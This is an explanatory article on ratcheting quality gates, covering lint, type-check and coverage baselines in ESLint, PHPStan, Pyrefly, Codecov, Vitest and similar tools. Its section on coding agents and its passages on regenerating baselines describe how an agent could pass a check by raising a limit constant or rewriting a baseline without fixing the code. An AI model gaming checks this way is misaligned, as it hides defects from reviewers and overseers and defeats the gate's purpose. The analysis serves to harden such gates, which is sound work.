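# Quality gates that only tighten, and whether coding agents can weaken them

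## What is a ratcheting quality gate?

A quality gate is an automated check that a change to a program's source code must pass before it joins the team's shared code. An ordinary gate holds all the code to one standard. A ratcheting quality gate, or ratchet, accepts the code's existing faults and rejects only changes that add to them. Whenever somebody fixes a fault, the limit drops to match, and it is not supposed to go back up. The name comes from the socket wrench. Stouffer explains in *Driving Continuous Improvement in D* that a ratchet lets the wrench swing both ways but turns the bolt only when the wrench moves clockwise. The maintainers of the D programming language's standard library similarly wanted the quality of their code only to improve.

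Programmers on a team usually edit a copy of the shared code, then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge their edits into a shared branch called the target branch. Colleagues can read the proposal and comment on it. When a pull request is opened, a continuous integration (CI) service runs the team's checks on it, and the team can set the service to block the merge if a check fails.

The checks come from several kinds of tools. A linter scans source code, without running it, for patterns that a rule forbids, such as an unused variable. A type checker looks for code that uses the wrong kind of value, such as text where a number belongs. A coverage tool measures test coverage, the share of the code that the team's tests execute. Linters and type checkers usually accept suppression directives, which are comments or annotations in the code that tell the checker to ignore a finding.

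### Why old code needs a different gate

A strict rule is hard to turn on in a codebase that is already years old. *A Scientific Approach to ESLint Governance in Legacy Projects* (quanru, 2020) describes a project, still in active maintenance, where ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, could fix 5,697 errors and 65 warnings automatically but left another 6,468 problems. The project used strict rule sets like those Airbnb publishes, and it had no reliable way to keep out code that broke them. If its CI service had required zero problems, nobody could have merged anything until all 6,468 were resolved.

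The usual ways to handle existing violations of a rule, according to ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025), are to fix them all up front, demote the rule from an error to a warning, switch it off in the offending files, or put a suppression directive at each violation. None of these works well. Sardesai and Teton-Landis report in *How we evolve code* that developers at the software company Notion ignored warnings or took them for optional suggestions, and the growing pile hid the problems that mattered. They also dislike fixing everything up front, because a few people rewriting a lot of code at once tend to introduce bugs and do no product work in the meantime. Switching the rule off in a file hides new violations as well as old ones. A suppression directive takes only one line, so the next person who breaks the rule can simply add another.

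Some teams do clean up existing violations first. The GitNation talk *Road to Zero Lint Failures* describes a company that blocked commits on lint errors. When a manager wanted something out fast, people got around the block by asking for exemptions or putting new code in a new class that the check didn't cover. The company responded by requiring every new lint rule to come with fixes for all existing violations before it could count as an error. This keeps the standard simple, but a rule with thousands of hard-to-fix violations probably never gets turned on.

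### The definition

A ratchet lets a team enforce the rule today and fix the old code whenever it likes. Write *m* for the count, the number of violations in the code as the pull request would leave it, and *b* for the baseline, the number stored on the target branch. Then:

- the change passes if *m* ≤ *b*;
- after the merge, *b* becomes min(*b*, *m*).

The team initially sets *b* to the current count, so nobody has to fix anything before the gate goes live. In *Of Rats and Ratchets*, matklad (2024) thinks it is crucial to add the ratchet before fixing existing problems, because fixes made without one tend to come undone a couple of years later.

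A commenter on Hacker News calls the same rule a low-water mark. The commenter's team of about 50 developers failed the build if its lint error count exceeded a stored number, and lowered that number whenever the count fell below it. The count went to zero "over the course of a year or so". This is one person's memory of one team, but it shows the rule working without a clean-up project.

For any change that passes, min(*b*, *m*) is just *m*. The min matters when an administrator forces through a change that raises the count. It keeps the old limit in place, so the gate keeps failing until someone repairs the code. A tool that copied the current count into the baseline would instead make the higher count the new limit. Mentu's *Ratchets*, the documentation of a small tool of this kind, describes the same safeguard, in which the command that updates baselines to current counts can only decrease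 them.

To see the rule at work, take quanru's 6,468 as the starting baseline and send four invented pull requests through the gate in turn.

| Pull request | Count *m* | Baseline *b* | Result | Baseline afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 violations | 6,471 | 6,468 | Fails | 6,468 |
| Fixes 10 | 6,458 | 6,468 | Passes | 6,458 |
| Adds 5 | 6,463 | 6,458 | Fails | 6,458 |
| Adds 1 and fixes 1 elsewhere | 6,458 | 6,458 | Passes | 6,458 |

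The pull request that adds 5 violations would have passed against the original limit of 6,468, because the ten fixes before it had brought the count below that limit. The difference between what the baseline allows and what the code contains is called slack. Without the automatic update, the next careless change can use up this slack. The last row shows a weakness in the gate, because a new violation went in and a total can't reveal it.

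The rule does not specify who or what writes the new number. Sardesai and Teton-Landis report that at Notion, a hook that runs just before a developer commits code lowers the allowance automatically. If such a hook fails to run, slack builds up unnoticed. The two-sided check avoids this by passing only if *m* = *b*, so even a count below the baseline fails until whoever made the change edits the baseline to match. In the table, the pull request with ten fixes would fail until its author changed 6,468 to 6,458 in the same pull request. Any slack makes the check fail, and the gate never has to write anything itself.

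Parallel work complicates both versions. Suppose two developers start from a baseline of 100. One fixes 5 violations and stores 95, and the other fixes 3 and stores 97. The documented way to resolve this conflict in *ratchets*, a command-line tool, is to keep the smaller number, 95. If the fixes don't overlap, the merged code contains only 92 violations, leaving a slack of 3 until the next update. A two-sided check would then fail, although neither developer did anything wrong.

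### qntm's script

The programmer who publishes as qntm described the two-sided design in a 2021 post, *Ratchets in software development*, which several later tools credit. The post's script searches source code for discouraged patterns by matching text, without parsing the language. It compares the number of matches for each pattern with an expected number written in the script. The script raises an error if there are too many matches or too few, and the error for too few includes congratulations and a request to lower the expected number.

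qntm also admits that the expected number sometimes had to go up again. Under the definition above that should never happen, and it's easy to see why it does. Suppose a pull request removes two uses of an old function and turns out to break something. Undoing it brings the two uses back, the count rises by two, and the gate blocks the repair. A limit that nobody could ever raise would be unusable, so somebody has to be able to raise it, and in qntm's design raising it means editing a number in a file.

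One of the two main complaints from Hacker News readers of the post was that the error for too few matches punishes people for removing a bad pattern, when leaving it alone is less work. The commenter who made this complaint suggested replacing the stored number with a comparison between the number of violations in the pull request and the number at the point where its branch split off from the main branch. This requires either a second count on every run or somewhere to keep the counts for each commit.

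The other complaint was about the gap in the last row of the table. One reader wondered whether a developer who badly wanted a forbidden function would delete a call elsewhere to make room for it, and another thought this sounded rare. A third, the only one to report experience, had run such a system about eight years earlier and found "add one, remove one" very common, mostly because a small edit would turn one type error into a different one on the same line. That experience suggests that swaps are accidental far more often than deliberate.

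Storing a list instead of a number solves much of this problem. matklad's example is a test for the rule that every file should open with a comment explaining it. The test finds the files without one and compares them with a list in the test's own code. This check is also two-sided: it fails if an undocumented file isn't on the list or if a documented file still is. If someone documents one file and adds an undocumented one, the number stays the same, but the test fails because the set has changed.

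According to Stouffer, the D maintainers also used lists. For each check, they listed the files that failed it, exempted those files, and removed each one from the list when someone fixed it. Public symbols without a code example fell from 624 to 328 after the release of version 2.076. Stouffer gives no comparison with a period before the ratchet, so it is unclear how much of the fall the ratchet caused. Exempting a whole file is also looser than setting a limit on the number of faults, because a file already on the list can gain more faults of the same kind.

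### The same design in Perfetto

Perfetto is an open-source toolkit for recording and analysing what a computer does while programs run. Its web interface is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. TypeScript has a type called `any` that turns off the checking for values of that type. The developers wanted to use `any` less, and they enforce this with a two-sided check in a script called `check_ratchet`, which refers to qntm's post (Android Open Source Project, 2023).

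An ESLint rule forbids `any`, so a developer who needs one must put a suppression directive on the line above. The script counts these directives in the interface's TypeScript files, because a search for the word "any" would also match ordinary English comments. It then compares the total with a constant, `EXPECTED_ANY_COUNT = 28`. A second constant allows four uses of a function that the developers want to retire. The script matches the exact text of one form of directive, so a comment that switched the rule off for an entire file would not add to the count.

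If the count is 29, the script prints the old and new numbers, a note that the change probably introduces additional uses, and a recommendation to use the stricter type `unknown`. If the count is 27, it prints congratulations and an instruction to open the script and set the constant to 27. The check fails in both cases, and the wrapper that runs the project's checks, which the Android Open Source Project (2025) also publishes, prints "Bad patterns detected" and a request to fix the violations by hand. A developer who has just removed an `any` therefore gets that message as well as the congratulations, which supports the complaint on Hacker News.

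Dearman (2023) began the script on 6 November 2023 and three days later set the limit for `any` at 73. The limit is 28 in one later version and 35 in another. Neither version is dated, so the limit may have gone up at some point.

Nothing in the script would have prevented that. The wrapper runs the ratchet when a change touches the interface code or the ratchet script itself, so editing the constant triggers the check. But the check compares the new code with the new constant, so a developer who adds one `any` and changes 28 to 29 in the same pull request passes. If *b′* is the baseline after the pull request, Perfetto's script tests whether *m* = *b′*. A strict ratchet would also require *b′* ≤ *b*, where *b* is the baseline on the target branch. The wrapper does compare old and new versions of a different file, a list of events. It fetches the version from the point where the branch split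 off and rejects any edit except adding a line at the end or marking an old line as removed. The ratchet has no such check, so whether the limit rises or falls depends on whoever writes the change and whoever reviews it.

### When the author is an agent

That was reasonable to depend on with human authors. A developer who raised the number knew what it was for, and a reviewer would see the edit and could ask about it. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, editing files, running the checks, and using the results to decide on its next edit. An agent trying to pass the check can edit the constant like any other line of text. Either raising the constant or removing an `any` makes the check pass, but changing 28 to 29 takes one step, while removing an `any` means working out the value's real type and perhaps repairing the code around it.

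The volume of work has changed too. Will Larson, who writes the blog lethain, counts 170 merged pull requests in his busiest seven days, about 24 a day. Of the 170, 153 came from a system for running agents in his company's cloud. There is no sign in his figures that any of them changed a limit. But a reviewer with 24 pull requests a day has much less time to notice that a limit has gone from 28 to 29, and a gate that takes its limit from the pull request under test will not catch the change.

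## How do lint and type-check baselines stop new violations?

ESLint has had a built-in ratchet, called bulk suppressions, since version 9.24.0, released in April 2025. It stores the baseline in `eslint-suppressions.json`. Perfetto's script sets one limit for all the interface code, but ESLint sets a separate limit for each rule in each file, so fixing a violation in one file doesn't make room for a new one in another.

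### ESLint's baseline, step by step

Take an invented TypeScript file, `src/orders.ts`, that uses `any` three times:

```
class Orders {
  load(id: any) { ... }
  price(item: any) { ... }
  label(text: any) { ... }
}
```

The team wants to forbid `any`. Somebody sets the rule to "error" in ESLint's configuration and runs `eslint --fix --suppress-all`. The `--fix` option repairs whatever ESLint can repair by itself, and `--suppress-all` writes the remaining violations into the baseline. (To do this for one rule only, there is `--suppress-rule`.) The entry for this file would be:

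```
{
  "src/orders.ts": {
    "@typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any": { "count": 3 }
  }
}
```

The entry contains no line numbers and no copy of the offending code. The team commits the baseline with the code so that every developer and the CI service use the same numbers. The baseline excludes rules set to "warning".

On each later run, ESLint counts the violations of each rule in each file and compares the result with the stored number.

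- If `orders.ts` still has three uses of `any`, ESLint reports none of them and the run passes.
- If it has four, ESLint reports all four and the run fails.
- If it has two, ESLint reports that some suppressions no longer apply, and the run fails again.

ESLint deliberately reports all four violations, including the three old ones. Its launch post explains that a count per file and rule gives no reliable way to tell which violations are recent. A developer who adds one `any` to a file that already had 60 will get 61 errors and will have to check their own edits to find the new one.

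The launch post and the current documentation differ on what happens when the code has fewer violations than the baseline allows. The post describes the message about leftover suppressions as a warning, which suggests that the run still passes. ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions* manual page describes it as an error that makes ESLint finish with a non-zero exit code, which CI services treat as a failure. A team that set up its CI from the launch post alone could be surprised when a pull request fails because its author fixed a violation. The author clears the error by running `eslint --prune-suppressions`, which removes allowances that the code no longer needs, and committing the new baseline.

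That makes ESLint's default a two-sided check like Perfetto's, except that a command makes the edit. According to the release notes for version 9.28.0 (ESLint, 2025), the original draft would have ended runs with leftover entries with exit code 2, and users asked for a way to ignore those entries. That version added the option `--pass-on-unpruned-suppressions`, which turns the report off.

The option is convenient, but it also brings back slack. If somebody gives `text` a proper type and nobody prunes the baseline, the allowance for `orders.ts` stays at three, and a later change can add an `any` without failing the check. A team that uses the option needs to prune at some other time, such as in a weekly job, or the baseline will keep allowing as many violations as the code used to have.

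For almost a year, ESLint applied the baseline only when run from the command line. Since version 10.1.0, programs that call ESLint through its API, such as code editors, can also apply it by turning on the `applySuppressions` setting (ESLint, 2026). Without that setting, an editor could presumably underline errors that the baseline suppresses on the command line.

### Other tools that count by file and rule

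Stylelint, a linter for the style sheets that control how web pages look, makes the same comparison. After a first run with `--suppress`, it leaves old problems out of its reports "unless there are more problems for the same rule in the same file", according to Stylelint's *Bulk suppressions*. Stylelint's developers still label the feature experimental.

Notion's ratchet, which dates from 2022, also stores a count for each file and rule. Sardesai and Teton-Landis explain that the company first kept these counts in JSON, the format ESLint uses, but developers who fixed errors in parallel ran into merge conflicts over whitespace and commas. The company switched to a plain-text table with one line per file and rule, so that two people fixing different files change different lines. Separate counts also keep parallel fixes in different files from producing a wrong total, because each fix lowers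 a different number.

Notion's original system has a gap when its hook fails to run, which the open-source version, eslint-seatbelt, closes. The tool's README, reproduced in Socket's *eslint-seatbelt*, describes two modes. On a developer's machine, each ESLint run lowers the allowances to match the code. In CI, the tool leaves the allowance file unchanged and fails if the code has more or fewer violations than the file lists, so a forgotten update blocks the merge.

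Automatic tightening can also remove allowances that are still needed. If a run finds no errors for a rule in a file, eslint-seatbelt sets that allowance to zero. Some teams run only the fast rules on developers' machines and leave the slow ones, which need type information, to CI. A local run would then set the slow rules' allowances to zero, and CI would reject old code that nobody had touched. The `keepRules` setting prevents this by listing the rules that a partial run should leave alone.

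The same method works for type checkers. RedisInsight, a graphical tool for Redis databases, has one baseline for each of its sub-projects. Each baseline records the number of TypeScript errors by file and error code, which identifies the kind of mistake. According to Redis' *type-check-baselines*, a set of instructions for the project's coding agents, CI fails if any of these counts goes up. It also fails if somebody fixes errors without updating the baseline.

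### How a tool recognises an old violation

A tool with a baseline compares each violation in the current code with the ones the team has already accepted. The details it compares are its matching key. A loose key lets new violations pass as old ones, while a strict key causes the tool to report old violations as new whenever somebody edits the code around them.

Nearly all these keys include the file's path. If a developer renames `orders.ts` to `purchases.ts`, ESLint finds three uses of `any` in a file with no allowance and reports them all. Moving a function into another file has the same effect. Sardesai and Teton-Landis call this the main friction in Notion's system, because whoever restructures the code must also update the paths in the baseline, but they consider it worth the trouble. The ESLint designers briefly planned to store absolute paths, but went back to relative paths when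 a reviewer pointed out that an absolute path from one developer's machine would match nothing on another's.

Within a file, the tools differ much more.

**A count** tolerates almost all edits. Developers can reorder the functions in `orders.ts`, rename every variable and run a formatter over the file, and the gate still passes as long as there are three uses of `any`.

**A code scope** limits the allowance to a named block instead of a whole file. The `eslint-bulk` command in Rush Stack, a collection of open-source tools for large JavaScript codebases, works this way. In *Bulk Suppressions*, Yang describes designing it at TikTok before ESLint had its own suppression feature. He thought that suppressing a rule for a whole file made it too easy to add new violations. Line numbers were too brittle because merging two branches could make them wrong, even after an engineer had corrected them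 by hand. He also tried matching the text of the error message, but too many ESLint rules print the same text for every violation.

He settled on an identifier for the enclosing piece of code, which he calls a `scopeId`. If the method `drive` of a class `Car` declares a variable in an outdated way, the baseline stores the rule, the file and the string `.Car.drive`. Engineers can then move lines around inside `drive` or re-indent the file without affecting the match. But if somebody renames the method to `steer`, its old violations will count as new, because nothing in the baseline matches `.Car.steer`.

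The entry contains no count, so once `drive` has one accepted violation of a rule, it can gain any number of further violations of that rule. Yang accepts this. He calls the problem "inherently statistical" and argues that suppressing a few blocks too many does no more harm than a new violation in a block that already had an old one. That is reasonable for short methods, but old violations tend to collect in long ones, and in an 800-line method the allowance is nearly as wide as the whole-file exemption he rejected.

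PHPStan, a checker for PHP, matches errors to its baseline by **file path and message**. Each entry holds the path, a pattern for the exact text of the error and a count. An example in PHPStan's *The Baseline* permits two errors in one file about an unused variable called `$container`. Moving the code within the file or re-indenting it doesn't change the message, so the entry still matches. If someone renames `$container`, PHPStan reports the errors under the new name. It also reports that the old entry matches nothing, unless the team has turned off `reportUnmatchedIgnoredErrors`.

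**A position** that includes the line number is the strictest key, but it goes out of date the fastest. Some type checkers therefore use only the column, which is where on its line the error starts. Adding ten lines at the top of a file then doesn't change the key, but re-indenting the code or lengthening a name earlier on the same line does. Pyrefly, Meta's Python type checker, compares the file, the kind of error and the starting column by default. Its makers took the idea of a baseline partly from basedpyright, another Python type checker. According to the release notes for basedpyright 1.18.0, an accepted error can resurface when somebody modifies the line it was on, as one would expect with a key based on position within the line.

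No tool gets this entirely right. Qodana, JetBrains' code checker, sorts problems into new, unchanged and absent. According to its manual page *Baseline*, old problems can show up as new if Qodana doesn't recognise them after someone restructures the code.

### Exchanging an old violation for a new one

A strict key produces false alarms, which annoy people, while a loose key can miss a new violation that replaces a fixed one. Suppose a developer gives `text` in the `label` method a proper type, which removes one `any`, and adds a new method, `refund(order: any)`, in the same pull request. The file still has three uses of `any`, so ESLint, Stylelint and Notion's system all pass the change.

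How much that matters depends on which `any` was added, and a count doesn't distinguish between them. An `any` that hides a mistake in a label's text will probably result in an ugly label, but one that hides a mistake in a refund could result in paying somebody the wrong amount.

Four edits to `orders.ts` show which keys catch an exchange, if we assume that every tool can read the file. Three of them fix `label` and add an `any` somewhere else: in a new method `refund(order: any)`, as a second parameter in `load(id: any, opts: any)`, or in a new method `print(page: any)` at the end of the class. The fourth adds `print` and fixes nothing. Some keys use columns, and the original uses of `any` start at columns 12, 15 and 15. The new one starts at column 17 in `refund`, 23 in `load` and 15 in `print`.

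| Matching key | Fix `label`, add `refund` | Fix `label`, second `any` in `load` | Fix `label`, add `print` | Add `print`, fix nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count per file and rule (ESLint, Stylelint, Notion) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Message and count (PHPStan) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Message without a count (a Pyrefly option) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
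| Code scope (`eslint-bulk`) | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Column (Pyrefly's default) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Columns in order (a Pyrefly option) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The message rows are for a rule that prints the same text for every `any`. If the message named the variable, as PHPStan's often do, each new violation would have different text, and both kinds of message key would catch it.

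The last column of the table matters most because it covers the case where the code gets worse, and two of the keys allow it. According to Pyrefly, this happens because one baseline entry covers every error that fits it, both under the default setting and under the option that matches on messages. For example, a new `any` that starts at column 15 fits an existing entry. The `column-ordered` option prevents this by matching the file's errors to the stored ones in order, so the number of accepted errors can't grow. However, the team has to update the baseline more often, and swapping two pieces of code can make an old error look new.

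Adding line numbers to the key would catch almost any exchange of one violation for another. ESLint's designers debated this before the feature existed, in the public GitHub discussion *feat: Introduce baseline system to suppress existing errors*. One reviewer posted a function that logs a message in one branch of an `if` and returns a value in the other, along with a version that swapped the contents of the two branches. The behaviour changed but the number of violations didn't. He preferred to store line and column because that would miss less, though he admitted it would raise more false alarms.

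The creator of PHPStan disagreed. His tool had had a baseline for almost five years, and he called it PHPStan's most popular feature by far. In his experience, a count was the right level of detail, and entries with line numbers would go out of date very quickly. If an error disappeared from one place in a file and the same error appeared in another, he thought it had most likely just moved. If somebody had actually fixed one and added another, "good for them". The proposal's author also favored counts. He saw the baseline as an agreement that a file may contain a certain number of errors from a certain rule, so replacing one of those errors with another from the same rule was allowed.

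PHPStan's creator also suggested a compromise in which the baseline could store each line number with the commit, or saved version of the code, that it came from. If a later change added a line at line 5, the tool would work out that the error on line 12 should now be on line 13. He warned that this takes more computation as the code moves further from the stored commit. ESLint chose to store counts. Another reviewer thought this was fine for a first version, but asked for each count to be stored in an object, `{ "count": 1 }`, so that a later version could store more.

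Neither side offered figures on how often people fix one violation and add another. The count seems good enough for accidental swaps, since the file ends up with the same number of violations. It looks weaker against an author trying to get past the gate, although even that author has to fix a real violation for each new one, which is much more work than changing the limit.

### Regenerating the baseline

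Each of these tools needs a command to create the baseline, and running that command again records whatever violations are in the code at that moment as accepted.

| Tool | Accepts every present violation | Only removes allowances |
|---|---|---|
| ESLint | `--suppress-all` | `--prune-suppressions` |
| `eslint-bulk` | `suppress --all` | `prune` |
| eslint-seatbelt | `SEATBELT_INCREASE=ALL` | Any ordinary local run |
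| basedpyright | `--writebaseline` | Automatic as errors disappear |
| Pyrefly | `--update-baseline` | `--prune-baseline` |
| PHPStan | `--generate-baseline` | Editing the file by hand |

Teams have good reasons to run the commands in the middle column. PHPStan's makers mention upgrades, where a new version of the checker finds errors that the old one missed in unchanged code, and a fresh baseline lets the team upgrade the same day. But the command can't distinguish those errors from one that a developer introduced five minutes ago.

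Suppose a developer adds a fourth `any` to `orders.ts` and the run fails. The developer runs `eslint --suppress-all`, which changes `"count": 3` to `"count": 4` in the baseline. The next run passes because ESLint reads the baseline from the same copy of the code that it is checking, just as Perfetto's script reads its constant. Nothing in `orders.ts` marks the new `any` as an exception. The only trace is one changed digit in a generated file, with no line number or reason. The command also covers every rule set to "error", so it would accept any violations of other rules that the developer hadn't noticed.

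After a linter or type checker upgrade, a regenerated baseline might have several hundred changed entries, nearly all legitimate, so a reviewer is unlikely to spot the one that came from a careless edit. The safest habit is to regenerate the baseline in a pull request that changes nothing else, so that none of the new entries can come from new code.

PHPStan makes it particularly easy to add new errors to the baseline by accident. After fixing errors, a developer can either delete their entries by hand or regenerate the whole file, which is quicker but also records any new errors. ESLint and Pyrefly avoid this with a separate command for removing fixed errors. Pyrefly's `--prune-baseline` drops entries that no longer match anything and never records a new error. However, leftover entries fail a Pyrefly run only if the team adds the flag `--error-stale-baseline`, so they can build up by default.

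Deleting the baseline doesn't get anybody past the gate. Without the file, ESLint reports every old violation again, and Pyrefly stops with an error if its configuration names a baseline it can't read. Getting past the gate requires a baseline file with higher violation counts.

A coding agent that can run the linter can usually also run the command that regenerates the baseline. In RedisInsight's instructions, Redis tells agents to fix the errors when CI reports more TypeScript errors than before, and not to run `tscheck:force` "to paper over them", but the command remains available. Qodana keeps its baseline on JetBrains' servers unless the team chooses a file, and only users with an editor's or administrator's role can change the server baseline. Changes made on the server don't appear in the pull request, so reviewers don't see them there as they would with a file. JetBrains recommends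 the file to teams that want their baseline under version control.

### The case for comments in the code

Some people prefer inline suppression comments to a separate baseline file. Each comment sits on or just above the line with the violation, so anyone reviewing the change sees the new violation and its suppression together. If someone moves the code to another file, the comment moves with it, and no path needs updating. Reviewers can also see when a change replaces one violation with another, because one comment disappears and another appears.

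PHPStan's makers recommend using code comments to ignore new errors that seem impossible to fix, rather than regenerating the baseline each time. The baseline can't point to the line with the error, and it has no room to explain why the team is ignoring it, which they describe as often crucial information. An error that nobody can fix would also stay in the baseline permanently, while they think a baseline should eventually be eliminated. *Following the lead*, from the guide for mypy-baseline, a tool that adds a baseline to the Python type checker mypy, also recommends comments for unavoidable new errors, but only as a last resort that developers shouldn't overuse.

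Old errors are different because there are so many of them. Yang objected to using suppression comments for them at TikTok because of the effect on code review. Engineers there were supposed to add a suppression comment only in special situations, and reviewers were supposed to ask for a justification when they saw one. Yang feared that if a tool added thousands of these comments overnight, reviewers would stop noticing them. Pyrefly's makers also recommend starting with a baseline when moving a large codebase from another type checker.

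Reformatting also causes problems for suppression comments. Pyrefly can insert one for every error in a project, but according to its instructions, the developer should then run a formatter, remove the comments that no longer apply, and repeat the whole sequence until both the formatter and the type check are clean. Two tools can also conflict if both require their comment on the line above an error.

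A suppression comment can let through new errors that a count would catch. When the software company Zip adopted the Python type checker Pyright, it wanted to block new errors without first fixing the old ones. Zip's *Alice Neel and static type checking* describes a script that put `# type: ignore` at the top of every existing Python file. A comment there silences the type checker for the whole file, so developers could add type errors to any old file and still pass the check, whereas ESLint's count would have caught the first new error.

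A baseline suits thousands of old violations that nobody has reviewed individually, while a comment suits a single exception that somebody has considered and can defend. If a team keeps to that division, the baseline should only shrink once the rule is on, apart from upgrades and renamed files, and reviewers have reason to question any other increase.

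## How do coverage ratchets work, and what can a coverage number hide?

A coverage ratchet records the fraction of the code that the tests run, and it tightens by going up, whereas lint and type-check baselines count faults and tighten by going down. A pull request can change that fraction by adding or deleting code or tests.

### Total coverage and changed-line coverage

Coverage tools count only executable lines, which leaves out comments and blank lines. A gate can use either of two figures:

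- total coverage = lines the tests run ÷ all executable lines in the codebase
- changed-line coverage = changed lines the tests run ÷ all executable lines the pull request adds or modifies

Many tools also compute these figures for functions or for branches, which are the separate paths that code can take at an `if`.

A ratchet on total coverage stores the highest total coverage reached so far. A pull request passes if total coverage with its changes applied is at least that high, and if coverage is higher, the stored figure rises to match after the merge. Changed-line coverage usually has a fixed minimum instead, such as 80%, because new lines have no earlier figure to compare with.

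Codecov, a service that collects coverage reports from CI, can evaluate a pull request on both. By default, its check on total coverage compares a pull request with the commit it builds on, according to Codecov's *Status Checks*. If somebody merges a change that failed the check, the next pull request only has to match the lower figure. A stored high-water mark would prevent this.

Some tools update the stored number themselves. Vitest, a JavaScript test runner, keeps its thresholds in a configuration file. Vitest's *coverage* manual page describes an `autoUpdate` option that rewrites them whenever current coverage is better. jest-it-up does the same for Jest, another JavaScript test runner, after each test run.

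### Allowing for noise

Coverage can vary slightly between runs even when the code hasn't changed. Battjmo (2025) ran Vitest's coverage report several times and got figures that differed by up to 0.03%. With `autoUpdate` on, Vitest raises the threshold to the highest result, and later runs fail because of this variation. Battjmo proposed letting teams supply a function that adjusts the new threshold, and Vitest's manual now includes one that rounds 95.85 down to 95.

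Rounding the threshold down stops the false alarms but lets some untested code through. If a codebase has 10,000 lines and the tests run 9,585 of them, a 95% threshold allows up to 89 new untested lines.

Codecov offers a tolerance, the number of percentage points coverage may drop without failing the check. Codecov's *Common Configurations* suggests 10 points as an example for teams with flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. That is a lot if the check compares coverage with the previous commit, because each pull request can then lower it by another 10 points. Two careless changes could take coverage from 80% to 60%. If the check instead used a stored high-water mark of 80%, the same tolerance would stop the second change, because coverage could not fall below 70%.

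### Three changes to a thousand lines

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 executable lines and the tests run 800 of them, so the high-water mark is 80%. The floor for changed lines is also 80%.

| Pull request | Total coverage afterwards | Total coverage ratchet | Changed-line floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes 100 covered lines | 700/900 = 77.8% | Fails | No changed lines to measure |
| Deletes 200 uncovered lines, adds 100 uncovered lines | 800/900 = 88.9% | Passes | 0/100 = 0%, fails |
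| Adds 300 lines, 250 of them covered | 1,050/1,300 = 80.8% | Passes | 250/300 = 83.3%, passes |

The pull request that deletes 100 covered lines might remove an old, well-tested feature. It adds no untested code but still fails the ratchet. To get back to 80% coverage of the remaining 900 lines, its author would have to write tests for 20 old lines unrelated to the change.

The pull request that replaces 200 uncovered lines with 100 new uncovered lines leaves less untested code than before. But total coverage rises by almost nine points because of the deletion, which hides the fact that none of the new code is tested. Only the changed-line floor catches this.

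Both gates accept the pull request that adds 300 lines, even though 50 of them have no tests. To require tests for those 50 lines too, the team would need a floor of 100% or a limit on the number of uncovered lines.

A Codecov configuration on the University of Maryland's code server sets a target of 78% for total coverage and a floor of 75% for changed lines. It lets total coverage drop by up to 5% because people sometimes delete fully covered code, which can lower the percentage. But that tolerance applies to every change, including ones that delete nothing.

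Codecov's default is more precise. According to its *Removed Code Behavior*, Codecov takes the deleted lines out of the old figure before comparing. When 100 covered lines are deleted, the old figure becomes 700/900, the same as the new one, so the change passes. In the swap, the old figure becomes 800/800, or 100%, so the new 88.9% fails. Both results are sensible, but the adjustment works only when the target is the previous commit's coverage, not a fixed percentage set by the team.

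Vitest also accepts a negative threshold, which limits the number of uncovered lines instead of the percentage. With a limit of 200, deleting covered code passes because 200 lines are still uncovered. The change that adds 300 lines fails because it leaves 250 uncovered, and the swap passes because it leaves only 100. This is essentially a lint baseline that counts untested lines as violations, and it too lets new violations through if enough old ones are removed.

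### The case against a total

covgate, a command-line tool for people and coding agents, only checks the lines or other units of code that a change touches. Its developers argue that well-tested old code subsidises untested new code. In their example, a 10,000-line codebase has 85% coverage and its gate requires 80%. A developer adds 200 untested lines, coverage falls to 83.3%, and the change passes. By the same arithmetic, the team could merge 625 untested lines before the gate failed.

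The example is convincing against a fixed threshold but less so against a ratchet, because a high-water mark of 85% would reject the 200 lines. covgate's other two arguments do apply to ratchets. Gating on total coverage penalizes people for deleting well-tested code that nobody needs any more, as in the table, and a drop of 0.3 points is much less useful to a developer than a message that 15 new lines in a particular file have no tests.

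An 80% floor on changed lines does not guarantee that total coverage stays flat or rises, although the developers also claim it does. In their own example, if the 200 new lines just meet the floor, 160 of them are covered, and total coverage falls from 85% to 8,660/10,200, or 84.9%. When a change only adds code, the new total lies between the old total and the coverage of the new lines. If new code kept just meeting the floor, total coverage would be 82.5% once the codebase had doubled, and it would keep falling towards 80%. A floor at least as high as the current total would prevent this, but somebody could still lower the total by deleting covered code or tests.

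covgate's main attraction for agents is that it runs in the agent's own workspace, so the agent gets the result without pushing its work and waiting for CI. The developer who wrote *Guardrails for Agentic Development* gets a similar effect with a tool that posts a coverage summary on the pull request. Coverage can never go down, new files must meet a minimum, and the agent can read which files need more tests and write them. The developer finds this useful because agents will skip whatever they decide is too hard, but gives no figures on how well it works.

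### Bernstein's two levels

The software project Bernstein uses both kinds of ratchet. Its *Coverage ratchet* describes a single file, `.coverage-baseline.json`, that holds a floor of 85% for changed lines and a high-water mark of 77.51% for total coverage.

On each pull request, a CI job runs diff-cover, a tool that finds changed lines without test coverage, and compares the result with the changed-line floor. After a change reaches the main branch, another job compares total coverage with the high-water mark, allowing a drop of 0.05 points for noise. If coverage has risen, the job opens a pull request to raise the mark. A weekly job can also propose raising the changed-line floor by one point, up to 90%, but its schedule is off by default.

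At first, neither the changed-line floor nor the total check blocks anything. A pull request below the floor gets a warning, but the job still reports success, and a drop in total coverage only produces a report. The team can make the floor blocking by removing one setting, which the maintainers advise doing once the gate rarely fires. The total check can never block a merge because it runs after merging. At most, it can turn a status light red, and someone then has to fix the drop.

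The maintainers have practical reasons for this caution. Changes land so quickly that the CI service cancels most runs on the main branch, and a cancelled run can leave a partial report that makes coverage look lower than it is. If the report is missing or malformed, the script prints a warning and skips the comparison, because documentation changes produce no report. Skipping is harmless while the check is advisory, but a blocking gate that did the same would let through a change that broke the coverage report.

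Unlike in covgate's example, Bernstein's floor of 85% is above its total coverage of 77.51%. Any purely additive change that meets the floor therefore raises the total.

### Tests that check nothing, and lines that don't count

A line counts as covered even if the test that ran it never checks the result.

Codecov's *Status Checks* page accidentally shows how full coverage can hide a bug. Its example is a function called `divide` that returns `x * y`. A pull request adds two lines that raise an error when `y` is zero or less. One test confirms that `divide(10, 1)` equals 10, and another confirms that `divide(1, 0)` raises the error. Changed-line coverage is now 100%, but the tests miss the bug because multiplying by 1 and dividing by 1 give the same answer. If the first test called `divide` without checking the result, coverage would still be 100%.

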